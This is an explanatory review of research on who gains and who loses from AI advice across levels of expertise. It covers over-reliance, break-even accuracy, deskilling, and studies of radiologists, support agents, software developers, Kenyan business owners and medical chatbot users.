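# Who gains and who is harmed when AI advice reaches users of differing expertise

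## How to tell whether AI advice helps or harms a user

AI advice is a prediction, answer or recommendation from an AI system that a person may accept, change or reject. Doctors receive it when software analyzes a scan, programmers when an assistant proposes code, and patients when they ask a chatbot about a symptom. Researchers in medicine, economics and computer science have compared how well people do such tasks with and without advice. The results vary a good deal between users, and researchers have long disagreed about how much of that variation comes from what the user already knows.

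In an experiment on skin diagnosis, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed laypeople photographs that included a dysplastic nevus, a mole that looks irregular but is not cancer. The AI model wrongly predicted melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A language model then generated an explanation for the prediction, which said that the mole was asymmetrical and that its colour and border also fitted the textbook warning signs. A layperson who has just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign has little reason to object. The doctors in the study diagnosed other skin diseases, but a doctor given this explanation would know that harmless moles can be lopsided and would probably have formed a diagnosis already. Xu makes this point in an interview with Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, saying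 that a clinician checks the explanation against a diagnosis already in mind, while a non-expert may use it to form an opinion.

If the mole had been a melanoma, the layperson who trusted the advice would have benefited, and a doctor who habitually dismissed such suggestions might have missed a cancer. One case is therefore very weak evidence of whether advice is good for a user.

### Performance and reliance

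The effect of AI assistance is how well a person or group does a task with AI advice (assisted performance) minus how well they do it without advice (unassisted performance). In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) calculated this effect for 140 radiologists who estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that a chest X-ray showed a given disease. The effect for each radiologist was their average error without AI minus their average error with it.

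That figure gives the outcome and leaves out the behaviour that produced it. Where a person and an AI system agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice, so *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance only for cases in which the two answers differ. When one of the two is right, there are four possible results, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists under slightly different names:

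| User's own answer | AI advice | User keeps own answer | User switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Harm avoided | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Error corrected |

Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right and better than one's own judgement. To observe either one directly, an experimenter has to record the person's answer before the advice appears. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured these behaviours objectively, and 20 of them recorded an answer first. Twenty of the 22 also tested people whom the review classes as novices. The most careful measurements of reliance therefore come mostly from people who know little about the task, which makes it difficult to compare them with experts.

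Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own evidence, which leads to over-reliance. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, takes its definition from Mosier and colleagues, who distinguished two kinds of error: missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm (omission) and acting on a false alarm (commission). *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports both kinds in an experiment with software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Prescribing errors fell by 58.8% when the software was correct and rose by 86.6% when it was incorrect, partly because participants overlooked dangers they would otherwise have caught.

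Deference is the habit of following the AI whether it is right or wrong. A deferential user does very well when the AI is right, so researchers cannot tell deference from good judgement in a trial that includes no wrong advice.

### Three measures of expertise

Expertise is knowledge or skill in the task. A layperson has no training in it, a novice is in or near training for it, and an expert practises it professionally. These labels describe a person's training or job, not how well they perform. Researchers have mostly measured expertise by credentials, years of experience, or unassisted performance on a test.

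Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, recorded the qualifications, experience and self-confidence of 481 German health workers, who judged from 30 photographs whether the skin around a chronic wound had gone soft from moisture. Those with a relevant qualification were right 85% of the time, against 73.2% for the rest. People with more than five years of experience scored 80.4%, and people with fewer scored 73.1%, but once the analysis controlled for qualification, self-confidence and other traits, the contribution of an extra year was indistinguishable from zero. All the recorded traits together explained about a quarter of the variation in accuracy, so they would have been a poor guide to who could judge the photographs correctly.

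How expertise is measured can change whether AI advice appears to help more expert or less expert users. *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model* reports on two radiologists who assessed lung tumours with and without a model's help. One had 26 years of experience and improved significantly with the model. The other had 15 years, performed better unassisted and did not improve significantly. The radiologist who improved was therefore the more expert of the two by years of experience but the less expert by unassisted performance. Two radiologists are too few to establish a general pattern, but much larger studies that record only one of these measures have the same ambiguity.

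The mismatch has several causes. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler point out that practice teaches people only when the task is predictable enough to give accurate feedback. They warn against judging expertise by reputation or fluent reasoning, since an astrologer may reason consistently and eloquently without predicting anything. Knowledge also goes out of date. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* cites studies that link longer medical practice to weaker knowledge and lower quality of care. Skill is also uneven within one person. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that a clinician with long general experience may know little about a particular presentation, so a senior doctor can be close to a beginner on a particular case.

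Measured skill is also imperfect, because a score from a dozen cases is partly luck and a test can leave out whatever makes the real task hard. Some researchers instead ask people how expert they feel. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) uses self-rated expertise because confidence in one's own competence strongly affects willingness to take advice. Self-rated expertise is therefore a reasonable predictor of who will take advice, but a doubtful guide to who should take it.

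### The average effect and the break-even accuracy

Three numbers determine whether a group gains from advice on average. Let p be the probability that the AI is right. Let g be the number of percentage points by which advice raises the group's accuracy on cases where the AI is right, and l the number of points by which it lowers accuracy on cases where the AI is wrong. Then:

average effect = p·g − (1 − p)·l

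The effect is zero when p·g = (1 − p)·l, so the group's break-even accuracy is p = l/(g + l). Above this accuracy, the group gains on average from the advice, and below it, the group would do better without the advice. As a rough example, if both percentages in the prescribing experiment refer to the same unassisted error rate, that rate cancels out and the break-even accuracy is 86.6/(58.8 + 86.6), or about 60%.

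Both g and l depend on the user, because people can gain only on cases they would have got wrong and lose only on cases they would have got right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a model of assisted accuracy from which both can be derived. If h is a person's unassisted accuracy, a is the rate at which they follow right advice that contradicts their own answer, and b is the rate at which they follow wrong advice that does so, then g = (1 − h)·a and l = h·b. Across ten datasets, the paper estimated a at 34% and b at 20%, so these people mostly kept their first answer whether the AI that contradicted it was right or wrong. The model assumes that a person and an AI err independently. In practice they tend to err on the same cases, so people have fewer right answers to lose when the AI is wrong.

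The table compares two invented users. The novice is right 60% of the time unassisted and follows contrary advice 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The expert is right 80% of the time unassisted and follows contrary advice 50% of the time when it is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. The last row shows the same expert after becoming less sceptical. The two right-hand columns give the average effect, in points, with an AI that is right 50% of the time and with one that is right 90% of the time.

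| User | h | a | b | g | l | Break-even | AI at 50% | AI at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential novice | 60% | 90% | 90% | 36 | 54 | 60% | −9 | +27 |
| Sceptical expert | 80% | 50% | 10% | 10 | 8 | 44% | +1 | +8.2 |
| Expert, less sceptical | 80% | 90% | 50% | 18 | 40 | 69% | −11 | +12.2 |

With the weak AI, the novice loses nine points and the sceptical expert gains one, so a researcher who ran that trial would report that advice helps people who can judge it. With the strong AI, the novice gains 27 points and the expert about eight, so the researcher would report that advice helps the least skilled most. The users are the same in both trials. For a user who follows right and wrong advice equally often, the break-even accuracy is the user's own unassisted accuracy. Weak performers can therefore benefit from fairly poor AI, though they have almost no way to protect themselves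 when its advice is wrong.

The expert's two rows show that the average effect can improve even as the advice harms more cases. Over 1,000 cases with the strong AI, the sceptical expert corrects 90 errors and abandons 8 right answers. After relaxing, the expert corrects 162 errors and abandons 40 right answers, so the average effect rises by four points even though five times as many right answers are lost.

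Something similar happens in real trials with good overall results. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions before and after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse overall. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. For most purposes that is a good result, but it looks worse if the 23 include a missed cancer and the 110 are mostly trivial. The formula misses this difference because it counts every error alike. Weighting the errors can fix this. If losing a right answer does k times as much harm as correcting a wrong one does good, the break-even accuracy becomes k·l/(g + k·l). With k at 5, the sceptical expert's break-even rises from 44% to 80%, and the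 novice's from 60% to 88%.

Research on older warning systems, in aviation and elsewhere, suggests that users often won't notice when an AI falls below their break-even point. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes a reliability threshold of around 75%, below which people may keep depending on automation even though they would do better to ignore it.

### Performance after the AI is gone

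The comparisons so far look at a person with and without advice at one time, but repeated use may also change h, the person's unassisted accuracy. Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone once had, and it appears as worse unassisted performance after a period of AI use. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work during training. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* argues that short-term accuracy alone cannot reveal such changes, because clinicians build competence through repeated problem-solving and corrective feedback, and AI may take over that work.

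The measured effect of assistance can also grow because the user's own skill has declined. Suppose that the sceptical expert's unassisted accuracy slips from 80% to 70% after a year with the strong AI, while the habits of following advice stay the same. Then g rises to 15, l falls to 7, and the effect of assistance grows from 8.2 points to 12.8. But the expert's assisted accuracy drops from 88.2% to 82.8%, and the expert is ten points less accurate whenever the system is down. A hospital that tracked only the effect of assistance would wrongly conclude that the tool had become more valuable.

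Researchers therefore need to test users again after removing the AI and compare their scores with those of people who worked without AI over the same period. Comparing experts with their own earlier scores may reveal much of the loss, but for novices that comparison can be badly misleading because it misses skills they never acquired. If a trainee scores 60% both before and after a year of AI-assisted work, while similar trainees without AI reach 75%, the trainee has lost no skill but has missed a 15-point improvement.

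There are four competing views of the evidence. One is that AI advice helps the weakest users most, because they have the most errors to correct and so the largest g. Another is that it helps users who can judge the advice, because they keep l small. A third, which Yu and colleagues concluded from their study of radiologists, is that expertise does not predict who gains, whether it is measured by specialty, years of experience or tested skill. The fourth is that people do better with AI but lose some of their own skill over time, and this loss shows only when they have to work alone.

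## The case that AI advice helps the least skilled most

Earlier waves of computing mostly raised the productivity of skilled and educated workers. Programmers had to give computers explicit instructions, and much of what a good technician or adviser knows is hard to write down. A language model learns from examples, so it can pick up habits that good performers have never put into words and pass them on as advice. A weak performer who follows the advice gets close to a good performer's answer, while a good performer mostly gets advice to do what they would have done anyway. The most detailed evidence for this view comes from a study of customer support.

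### Customer-support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large business-software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers were owners of small American businesses with problems ranging from lost passwords to payroll taxes. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some agents an assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The assistant's developer had trained it further on past chats and their outcomes, giving extra weight to chats by top performers. It suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore, and linked to technical documents. It made no suggestions on topics with too little training data.

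Only two people trained agents to use the tool, and the budget was limited, so members of the same team got access at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how each agent's output changed after getting access with how output changed over the same months among agents still waiting for it. This is weaker than random assignment because managers chose who went first. A randomised pilot with about 50 agents gave similar results, but the researchers had no data on its control group, so they compared the pilot agents with all other agents without access.

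Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. They finished each chat sooner and handled more chats at once, while the share of problems they resolved and the satisfaction of their customers barely changed. (The working paper that Brynjolfsson and colleagues circulated in 2023 gave 14%, and 34% for novice and low-skilled agents. The journal version replaced those figures.)

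Gains varied widely between agents. The study measured skill by combining each agent's speed, resolution rate and customer ratings from before they had the assistant. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour with it. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in output, and their resolution rate and customer ratings fell slightly. Results by length of service were similar. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more problems per hour, while those with more than a year's service resolved no more than before. Each analysis controlled for the other measure, so newcomers gained more than equally skilled veterans. Agents who rank low after a bad spell tend to recover anyway, which can exaggerate gains of this kind, but the researchers found no strong sign of this in the raw data.

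New agents who had the assistant from the start were resolving 2.5 problems per hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

The quality of the best agents' work fell only slightly, but the decline counts against the assumption that experts can simply ignore advice they do not need. Agents at every skill level adopted a larger share of the suggestions over time, and the strongest increased their use as quickly as the weakest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the advice may have distracted top agents, or led them to send an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. The second explanation would be a mild form of over-reliance, in which users accept passable advice when their own judgement is better.

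Occasional software failures showed how agents performed without the assistant. During these outages, agents who had used it for about three months still finished chats faster than before they got it, while those who had used it for one month were not much faster than at the start. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning, but not among those who often deviated from them. The agents who improved seem to have learned something, because if they had merely been copying suggestions, their chats should have returned to the old length. But outages were rare, the estimates are noisy, and the researchers could measure only how long these chats lasted, so the faster chats may not have solved the customers' problems.

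### Writing, consulting and brain scans

In two 2023 experiments on office work, less skilled participants accounted for most of the improvement from using AI, and the gap between strong and weak performers narrowed, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In an online experiment published in *Science*, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave some participants access to ChatGPT for professional writing tasks, and those participants finished sooner. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave management consultants access to GPT-4. The consultants who used it produced better work on some consulting tasks but did worse on a task beyond the model's abilities.

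The consultants' failure shows that this whole view depends on the AI system having good practice to spread. The "jagged frontier" of the title is the irregular line between tasks that a model does well and tasks that seem similarly difficult but that it does badly. That line has moved a long way since 2023, so the task GPT-4 failed is weak evidence of what current models get wrong.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a later field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, that also complicates the result from customer support. Generative AI improved agents' interactions with customers but not the rate at which problems got resolved, and it disrupted the workflow of the top-performing agents. The disruption agrees with the earlier study's finding about the best agents, but the lack of improvement in resolution shows that smoother conversations don't necessarily mean more problems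 get solved.

The clearest recent support in medicine comes from a brain MRI study that Severin Schramm and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published in *Radiology* in May 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much*, twelve doctors each read 40 scans. Four were qualified neuroradiologists, four were radiology residents, and four were neurology or neurosurgery residents with no formal training in radiology. The doctors described each scan in writing and listed the three most likely diagnoses. GPT-4.1 then suggested diagnoses from that description, and the doctor could revise the list. An answer counted as correct if the list included the true diagnosis. The researchers also gave the descriptions to two other models, and the last column shows the range of accuracy across all three models.

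| Readers | Without AI | With GPT-4.1 | Gain in points | Accuracy of the models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 62.6% | 19.4 | 63.2–67.1% |
| Radiology residents | 59.6% | 74.4% | 14.7 | 71.8–77.6% |
| Neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 87.5% | 4.4 | 78.8–83.8% |

The neuroradiologists' gain was not statistically significant, even though they received the best advice. The models did better with their descriptions, which were the most correct and complete. The residents outside radiology got worse advice but gained over four times as much, because that advice was still far better than their own first answers.

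Much of that difference comes from how many mistakes each group made without AI. The neurology and neurosurgery residents missed 56.8% of diagnoses unaided, and assistance removed about a third of those misses. The neuroradiologists missed far fewer, and assistance removed about a quarter of them. The groups look more alike when the benefit is measured as a share of misses removed, though the comparison is rough because each group had only four readers. Even with AI, the neurology and neurosurgery residents were still 20 points less accurate than neuroradiologists without it.

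The study's cases also favoured the AI. They came from a single academic centre, according to *LLM Support in Brain MRI Shows an Expertise Paradox*, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult scans, where doctors are most likely to want suggestions. A list of possible diagnoses adds little on a routine scan that a radiologist recognises at once. A separate study of 127 brain tumours, described in ReachMD's *Examining LLM Assistance in Brain Tumor MRI Interpretation* (2026), had fewer readers. Its radiology trainees also improved after seeing suggestions from language models, but they worked from a single slide of selected images for each patient, much less than a radiologist normally sees.

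### Experienced software developers

The second half of this view is that experts gain little from AI advice or even lose by it. The best-known evidence is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

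The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The developers had predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Screen recordings showed them spending less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted.

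The slowdown fits this view in one way, since it was larger on the tasks the developers knew best. The developers said their own experience made it hard for AI to help, and complained that it lacked unwritten knowledge of the project. But Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to establish any of these explanations, and they thought people working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code might well gain a lot.

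*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second METR trial, which began in August 2025 and used newer tools. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. For those ten, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new recruits, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but neither estimate shows the slowdown found in the first trial.

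The true gain was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most. Some developers also ran several AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps) at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

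By late 2026 the claim that experts gain nothing from AI looks out of date, at least in software. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave participants eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of its older model Opus 4.6 achieved in the full eight. The pilot compared two models, so it did not measure the gain over working alone. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI assistance accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The people receiving that assistance are specialists. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, but even the lower end is hard to reconcile with the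 idea that advice only slows experts down.

Speeding up an expert's work does not always speed up the organisation. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from 718 firms and found that coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. With agents, reviews took longer and more code needed revision. If the more experienced engineers do the reviewing, some of the time AI saves one programmer is offset by the extra time an expert spends on review, which a trial that timed only the writing of code would not measure.

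### Why weak performers gain more, and what this predicts

The AI learns from many examples of a task, including the work of people who do it well, and then offers an answer to someone facing a similar case. Following the advice improves the result if that person's own answer would have been worse, but if their answer would have been as good, the advice only adds reading time.

The formula for the average effect can express this. Let p again be the probability that the AI is right and h the user's unassisted accuracy, and suppose that all users follow contrary advice at the same rate f, whether it is right or wrong. In the model of Berger and colleagues, the average effect then becomes:

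average effect = p·(1 − h)·f − (1 − p)·h·f = f·(p − h)

The gain is thus proportional to how much more accurate the AI is than the user. If the AI is right 80% of the time and everyone follows 60% of contrary advice, a user who is right 50% of the time gains 18 points, one who is right 70% of the time gains 6, and one who is right 90% of the time loses 6. Checking advice also takes time and effort, and if it takes everyone about the same amount, the strongest users are the first to find that the benefit doesn't justify it.

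The MRI results come close to this for the less expert groups. The models were between 20 and 24 points more accurate than the neurology and neurosurgery residents, who gained 19.4 points and so ended up about as accurate as the AI. The neuroradiologists were already about as accurate as the models, so the formula predicts a gain of less than one point, but they gained 4.4. The difference may be due to chance, or the neuroradiologists may have been good at picking out the useful suggestions. The formula is also less exact when readers list three diagnoses, because they can replace a weak third guess with the AI's suggestion and keep a correct first one.

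The customer-support study tests this more directly, because the same agent is experienced with some problems and inexperienced with others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues held constant how common a problem was overall, and so roughly how much training data the AI had on it. The assistant shortened chats by 15% on the problems an agent had met least and by 10% on those the agent had met most. Advice therefore helped agents most with the problems they knew least about, whatever their general level of skill. The largest savings came on moderately rare questions, which the AI had seen often enough to answer and most agents had not, rather than on the questions the AI handled best.

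The same study looked for signs that good practice had spread. The similarity between weak and strong agents' messages, scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.55 to 0.61 after they got the assistant, and the weak agents had changed their writing more. For comparison, an agent's own messages scored 0.67 from one month to the next. Changes in what customers asked about could account for some of the increase, so this evidence is only suggestive.

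If the mechanism is right, people's unassisted performance should predict who will gain from AI advice, contrary to the view that expertise does not predict this. Better AI should also help increasingly skilled people, with the least skilled still gaining most. METR's developers seem to have moved from a loss to a probable gain, which fits this prediction, but neither trial included beginners for comparison.

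The view that advice helps the least skilled most conflicts most sharply with the view that it helps those able to judge it in cases where the AI is often wrong. If everyone follows advice at the same rate, the most accurate users lose most from bad advice, whereas experts should lose least if they can tell good advice from bad. Only a trial with plenty of wrong advice can distinguish between the two views.

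In most of the tasks that support this view, people could use the AI's output with little or no change. The support assistant wrote replies that were ready to send and made no suggestions on topics it had too little information on. Nobody scored each suggestion for correctness, but the overall resolution rate did not fall. ChatGPT produced finished prose for the writing tasks, and the MRI readers received a short list of possible diagnoses that included the right one in most cases. Conditions were similar in an early programming experiment cited by Becker and colleagues, in which developers with AI finished 56% faster. Their task was to write a basic web server, which resembled much of the AI's training data, and they could see the automatic tests that the server had to pass.

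METR's first trial differed from these studies because its developers were more expert and because they usually rejected or had to rewrite the AI's code. The slowdown might therefore have come from their expertise, the poor fit between the code and the project, or both. A newcomer to the same project, with less knowledge to fall back on, might have saved time but might also have accepted code that a developer with five years on the project would have thrown away.

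## The case that AI advice helps those who can already judge it

To benefit from AI advice, users have to describe their problem well enough to get a useful answer, decide which suggestions to act on, and put those suggestions into practice. People who are already good at a task tend to be better at all three. Weak performers may have more room to improve, but on this view they achieve less of the possible improvement, and may even do worse by acting on the wrong suggestions. Giving everyone the same AI would then widen the gap between strong and weak performers.

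### Business owners in Kenya

The main evidence comes from a field experiment that Otis, Clarke and colleagues describe in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. In 2023 they recruited 640 Kenyans who ran small businesses, many of them in food, clothing or farming. They randomly chose 322 to receive a WhatsApp adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and usually answered a business question with three to five suggestions. The other 318 got links to standard business training guides, which hardly anyone seems to have used.

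The researchers surveyed revenue and profits three times before the owners got the adviser and four times in about the two months after. They classed owners whose businesses had been above the median beforehand as high performers and the rest as low performers. Expertise here therefore means performance without the adviser, although a shop's profits also depend on location, capital and luck.

The adviser had no detectable effect on average. Low performers did nearly 10% worse than similar owners without it, while high performers may have done over 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger than for the gain. After a correction for testing several groups, the p-value was 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain, against the usual cut-off of 0.05. The difference between the two groups, which the researchers had planned to test, was also significant. Frequent use of ChatGPT before the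 experiment made no significant difference, so practice with AI does not seem to explain who gained.

Low and high performers asked for similar things. The median low performer sent nine messages and the median high performer eight, and both received a median of 15 suggestions. In a working paper on the same experiment, Otis and colleagues (2024) trained a program to guess from an owner's questions whether the owner was a high or a low performer. It was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, and it did equally badly when guessing from the adviser's answers.

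When the researchers asked owners what they had changed, low performers with the AI adviser were 12 percentage points more likely to mention discounts or advertising than low performers without it. High performers showed no such increase, and more often described changes specific to their business. One began renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe, and another found a different power source for blackouts. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis et al., 2026) also describes a car-wash owner who introduced a popular detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers. Otis and colleagues argue that every owner received a mix of generic and specific ideas, and that high performers had the judgement to pick the ones that suited them.

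The experiment is stronger evidence for the difference in results than for this explanation. Otis and colleagues looked for the cause after seeing the results, and they relied on owners' short descriptions of what they had changed. Discounts and advertising are not mistakes in themselves. Among owners without the adviser, 55% of high performers mentioned them, compared with 41% of low performers. The adviser therefore brought low performers up to roughly the rate already normal in stronger businesses. Perhaps they copied something that works for a shop with healthy margins but that they could not afford. Some may also have been paying for changes that needed more than two months to bring in customers.

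Carrying out advice badly could produce the same pattern as choosing it badly, and one low performer's chat suggests that poor execution played a part. A milk seller asked what else to stock, and the adviser listed tea and coffee, cereal, bread, sweeteners and other dairy products. The seller chose dairy products, a sensible choice for someone who already sold milk, but could not find a reliable supplier. Customers disliked the new products, and yoghurt failed.

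A high performer who ran a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus made more use of local knowledge. When the adviser suggested distinctive dishes, the owner objected that they would cost more than low- and middle-income customers would pay. The owner also doubted its suggestion to collect customer feedback, because many customers were passengers passing through. The owner tried a special menu anyway, reported fair returns and asked whether to replace the whole menu. The adviser recommended adding one dish at a time. The researchers picked these two chats as examples, so the chats cannot show how common either experience was.

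### What patients leave out

The researchers coached the Kenyan owners in asking. They told them to describe their situation in detail and follow up on the answers, and gave the example of a sugarcane farmer who mentions the plot's size, its location and a drought. The experiment is therefore a fairly good test of selecting and executing together, but it may understate how much asking matters to people without such coaching.

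Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) studied people without that help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a trial in which 1,298 members of the British public worked through medical scenarios written by doctors. According to Reuters (2026), the ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. Participants had to name the likely condition and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance or treating the problem at home. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked, which was mostly Google. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

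| Task | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a relevant condition | 94.9% | Below 34.5% |
| Choose the right course of action | 56.3% | Below 44.2% |

People with a language model did no better on either task than people without one.

Participants had in front of them all the symptoms and medical history the models needed, but many did not type everything in. About half of the mistakes seem to have come from what users left out, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). One participant reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but did not say where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the scenario described gallstones.

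Small differences in wording also mattered. Two participants with the same scenario told GPT-4o about a bad headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. One described the headache as terrible, and the model suggested it was a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room. The other added that it had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and the model recommended going to an emergency room. A doctor would know to mention or ask about sudden onset, because it is a warning sign of bleeding on the brain. Bean told the newspaper that users should not have to find the perfect question and chatbots should ask for missing details, as doctors do.

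Participants also struggled to tell good information from bad, and the models often gave both in the same conversation. A participant could therefore see a correct diagnosis and still not give it as their answer.

These problems explain much less of the failure to choose the right course of action. The models alone were wrong nearly half the time on that task, so even a user who asked perfectly and followed every answer would often have made the wrong choice. The gap in accuracy between the models alone and their users was about 12 percentage points, compared with 60 for identifying the condition.

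The trial also had no group of doctors using the same chatbots, so it cannot show that experts would have gained more. The brain MRI study did compare experts with residents. The residents got worse advice because their descriptions were poorer, but they still gained more than the experts.

Developers often test medical chatbots with exam questions or with simulated patients, which are programs that play the person seeking help. Bean and colleagues found that neither kind of test predicted the failures of their human participants. A likely reason is that a simulated patient works from a complete description and writes clearly, so the chatbot receives the important symptoms. Real people forget details, leave out those they think are irrelevant, or miss the right diagnosis in a long reply. A simulation could include these mistakes, but its designers would first need good data on how people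 behave.

The models in the trial are now old, and the Star reports that OpenAI has phased out the GPT model that participants used. The company says its newer models make far fewer serious mistakes on health questions, and its figures suggest that ChatGPT has become about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. That could help, because a patient doesn't need to know that sudden onset matters if the chatbot asks about it. But these figures describe only the chatbot's behaviour. In the trial, a model that almost always recognised the condition was of little help to the people using it, so only a new trial with real users can show how much difference the newer models make.

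### Programmers and data analysts

The evidence from software development on who benefits is mixed. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to over 30 million contributions to open-source projects. They then tracked how the individual output of about 100,000 American programmers changed between 2019 and 2024. Moving from no AI to having AI write 29% of one's code, the estimated American average at the end of 2024, was associated with a 3.6% rise in contributions.

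Experienced programmers' contributions rose by 6.2%, while early-career programmers showed no significant change. Yet newcomers used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% among the most experienced. Experienced programmers who used AI also tried more new combinations of software libraries, which may mean that AI helped them move into unfamiliar kinds of work.

Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced programmers understand AI-written code and spot mistakes in it faster than less experienced ones. The study cannot test this because its data show what people contributed, not how they worked. It also did not measure the quality of the code. Programmers may use AI more when they would have been productive anyway, which would inflate the estimates of its effect, but errors in detecting AI-written code probably lower them.

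In Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, Daniotti says that beginners "hardly benefit at all". The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because a beginner who finished the same number of contributions in half the time would show no gain in the study.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues asked 20 data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers at a large technology company to think aloud while they used an AI coding agent for 30 minutes. The researchers classed eight as experts and twelve as novices based on the participants' own ratings of their experience and confidence in data science, so some of the "novices" were senior people in other jobs.

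The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. An agent with no guidance tended to build the substitute from the same measurements it then used for prediction. For example, if the agent labels everyone with few meetings as a likely leaver and then predicts leaving from the number of meetings, the model will look very accurate only because it has recovered the agent's own rule.

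Experts broke the task into steps, explored the data and questioned the agent's choices more often than novices did. When the researchers asked participants what they had built and how it worked, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%. But checking took time, and only two of the eight experts produced a full working analysis with example results, compared with six of the twelve novices. The experts' work scored slightly higher for validity, 59% against 50%, but the sample was too small to show a clear difference.

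Expertise also did not protect people who left most of the work to the agent. Of the 15 participants who built a model, eleven had the circular flaw in theirs, and none of the eleven, including four experts, noticed it. One expert gave the task to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Another, a data scientist, answered every question about the work correctly but had completed only an eighth of it. A designer with little knowledge of data science sent two prompts, completed everything, and could not explain how the model worked.

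Participants then reviewed a flawed plan and a flawed analysis without AI, which tested their judgement separately from their ability to direct an agent. More than half caught most of the errors that were plain from the text, but almost nobody caught errors that required checking a claim against the figures. All 20 participants missed one error where the analysis reported correlations of about −0.005, which is practically zero, and then explained what a negative relationship would mean.

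Ma and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for larger studies to test. The study's time limit probably made careful work look worse than it would in an ordinary job, since the company had given applicants several days for the same task. Even so, the study weakens the assumption that experts will always use the judgement they have.

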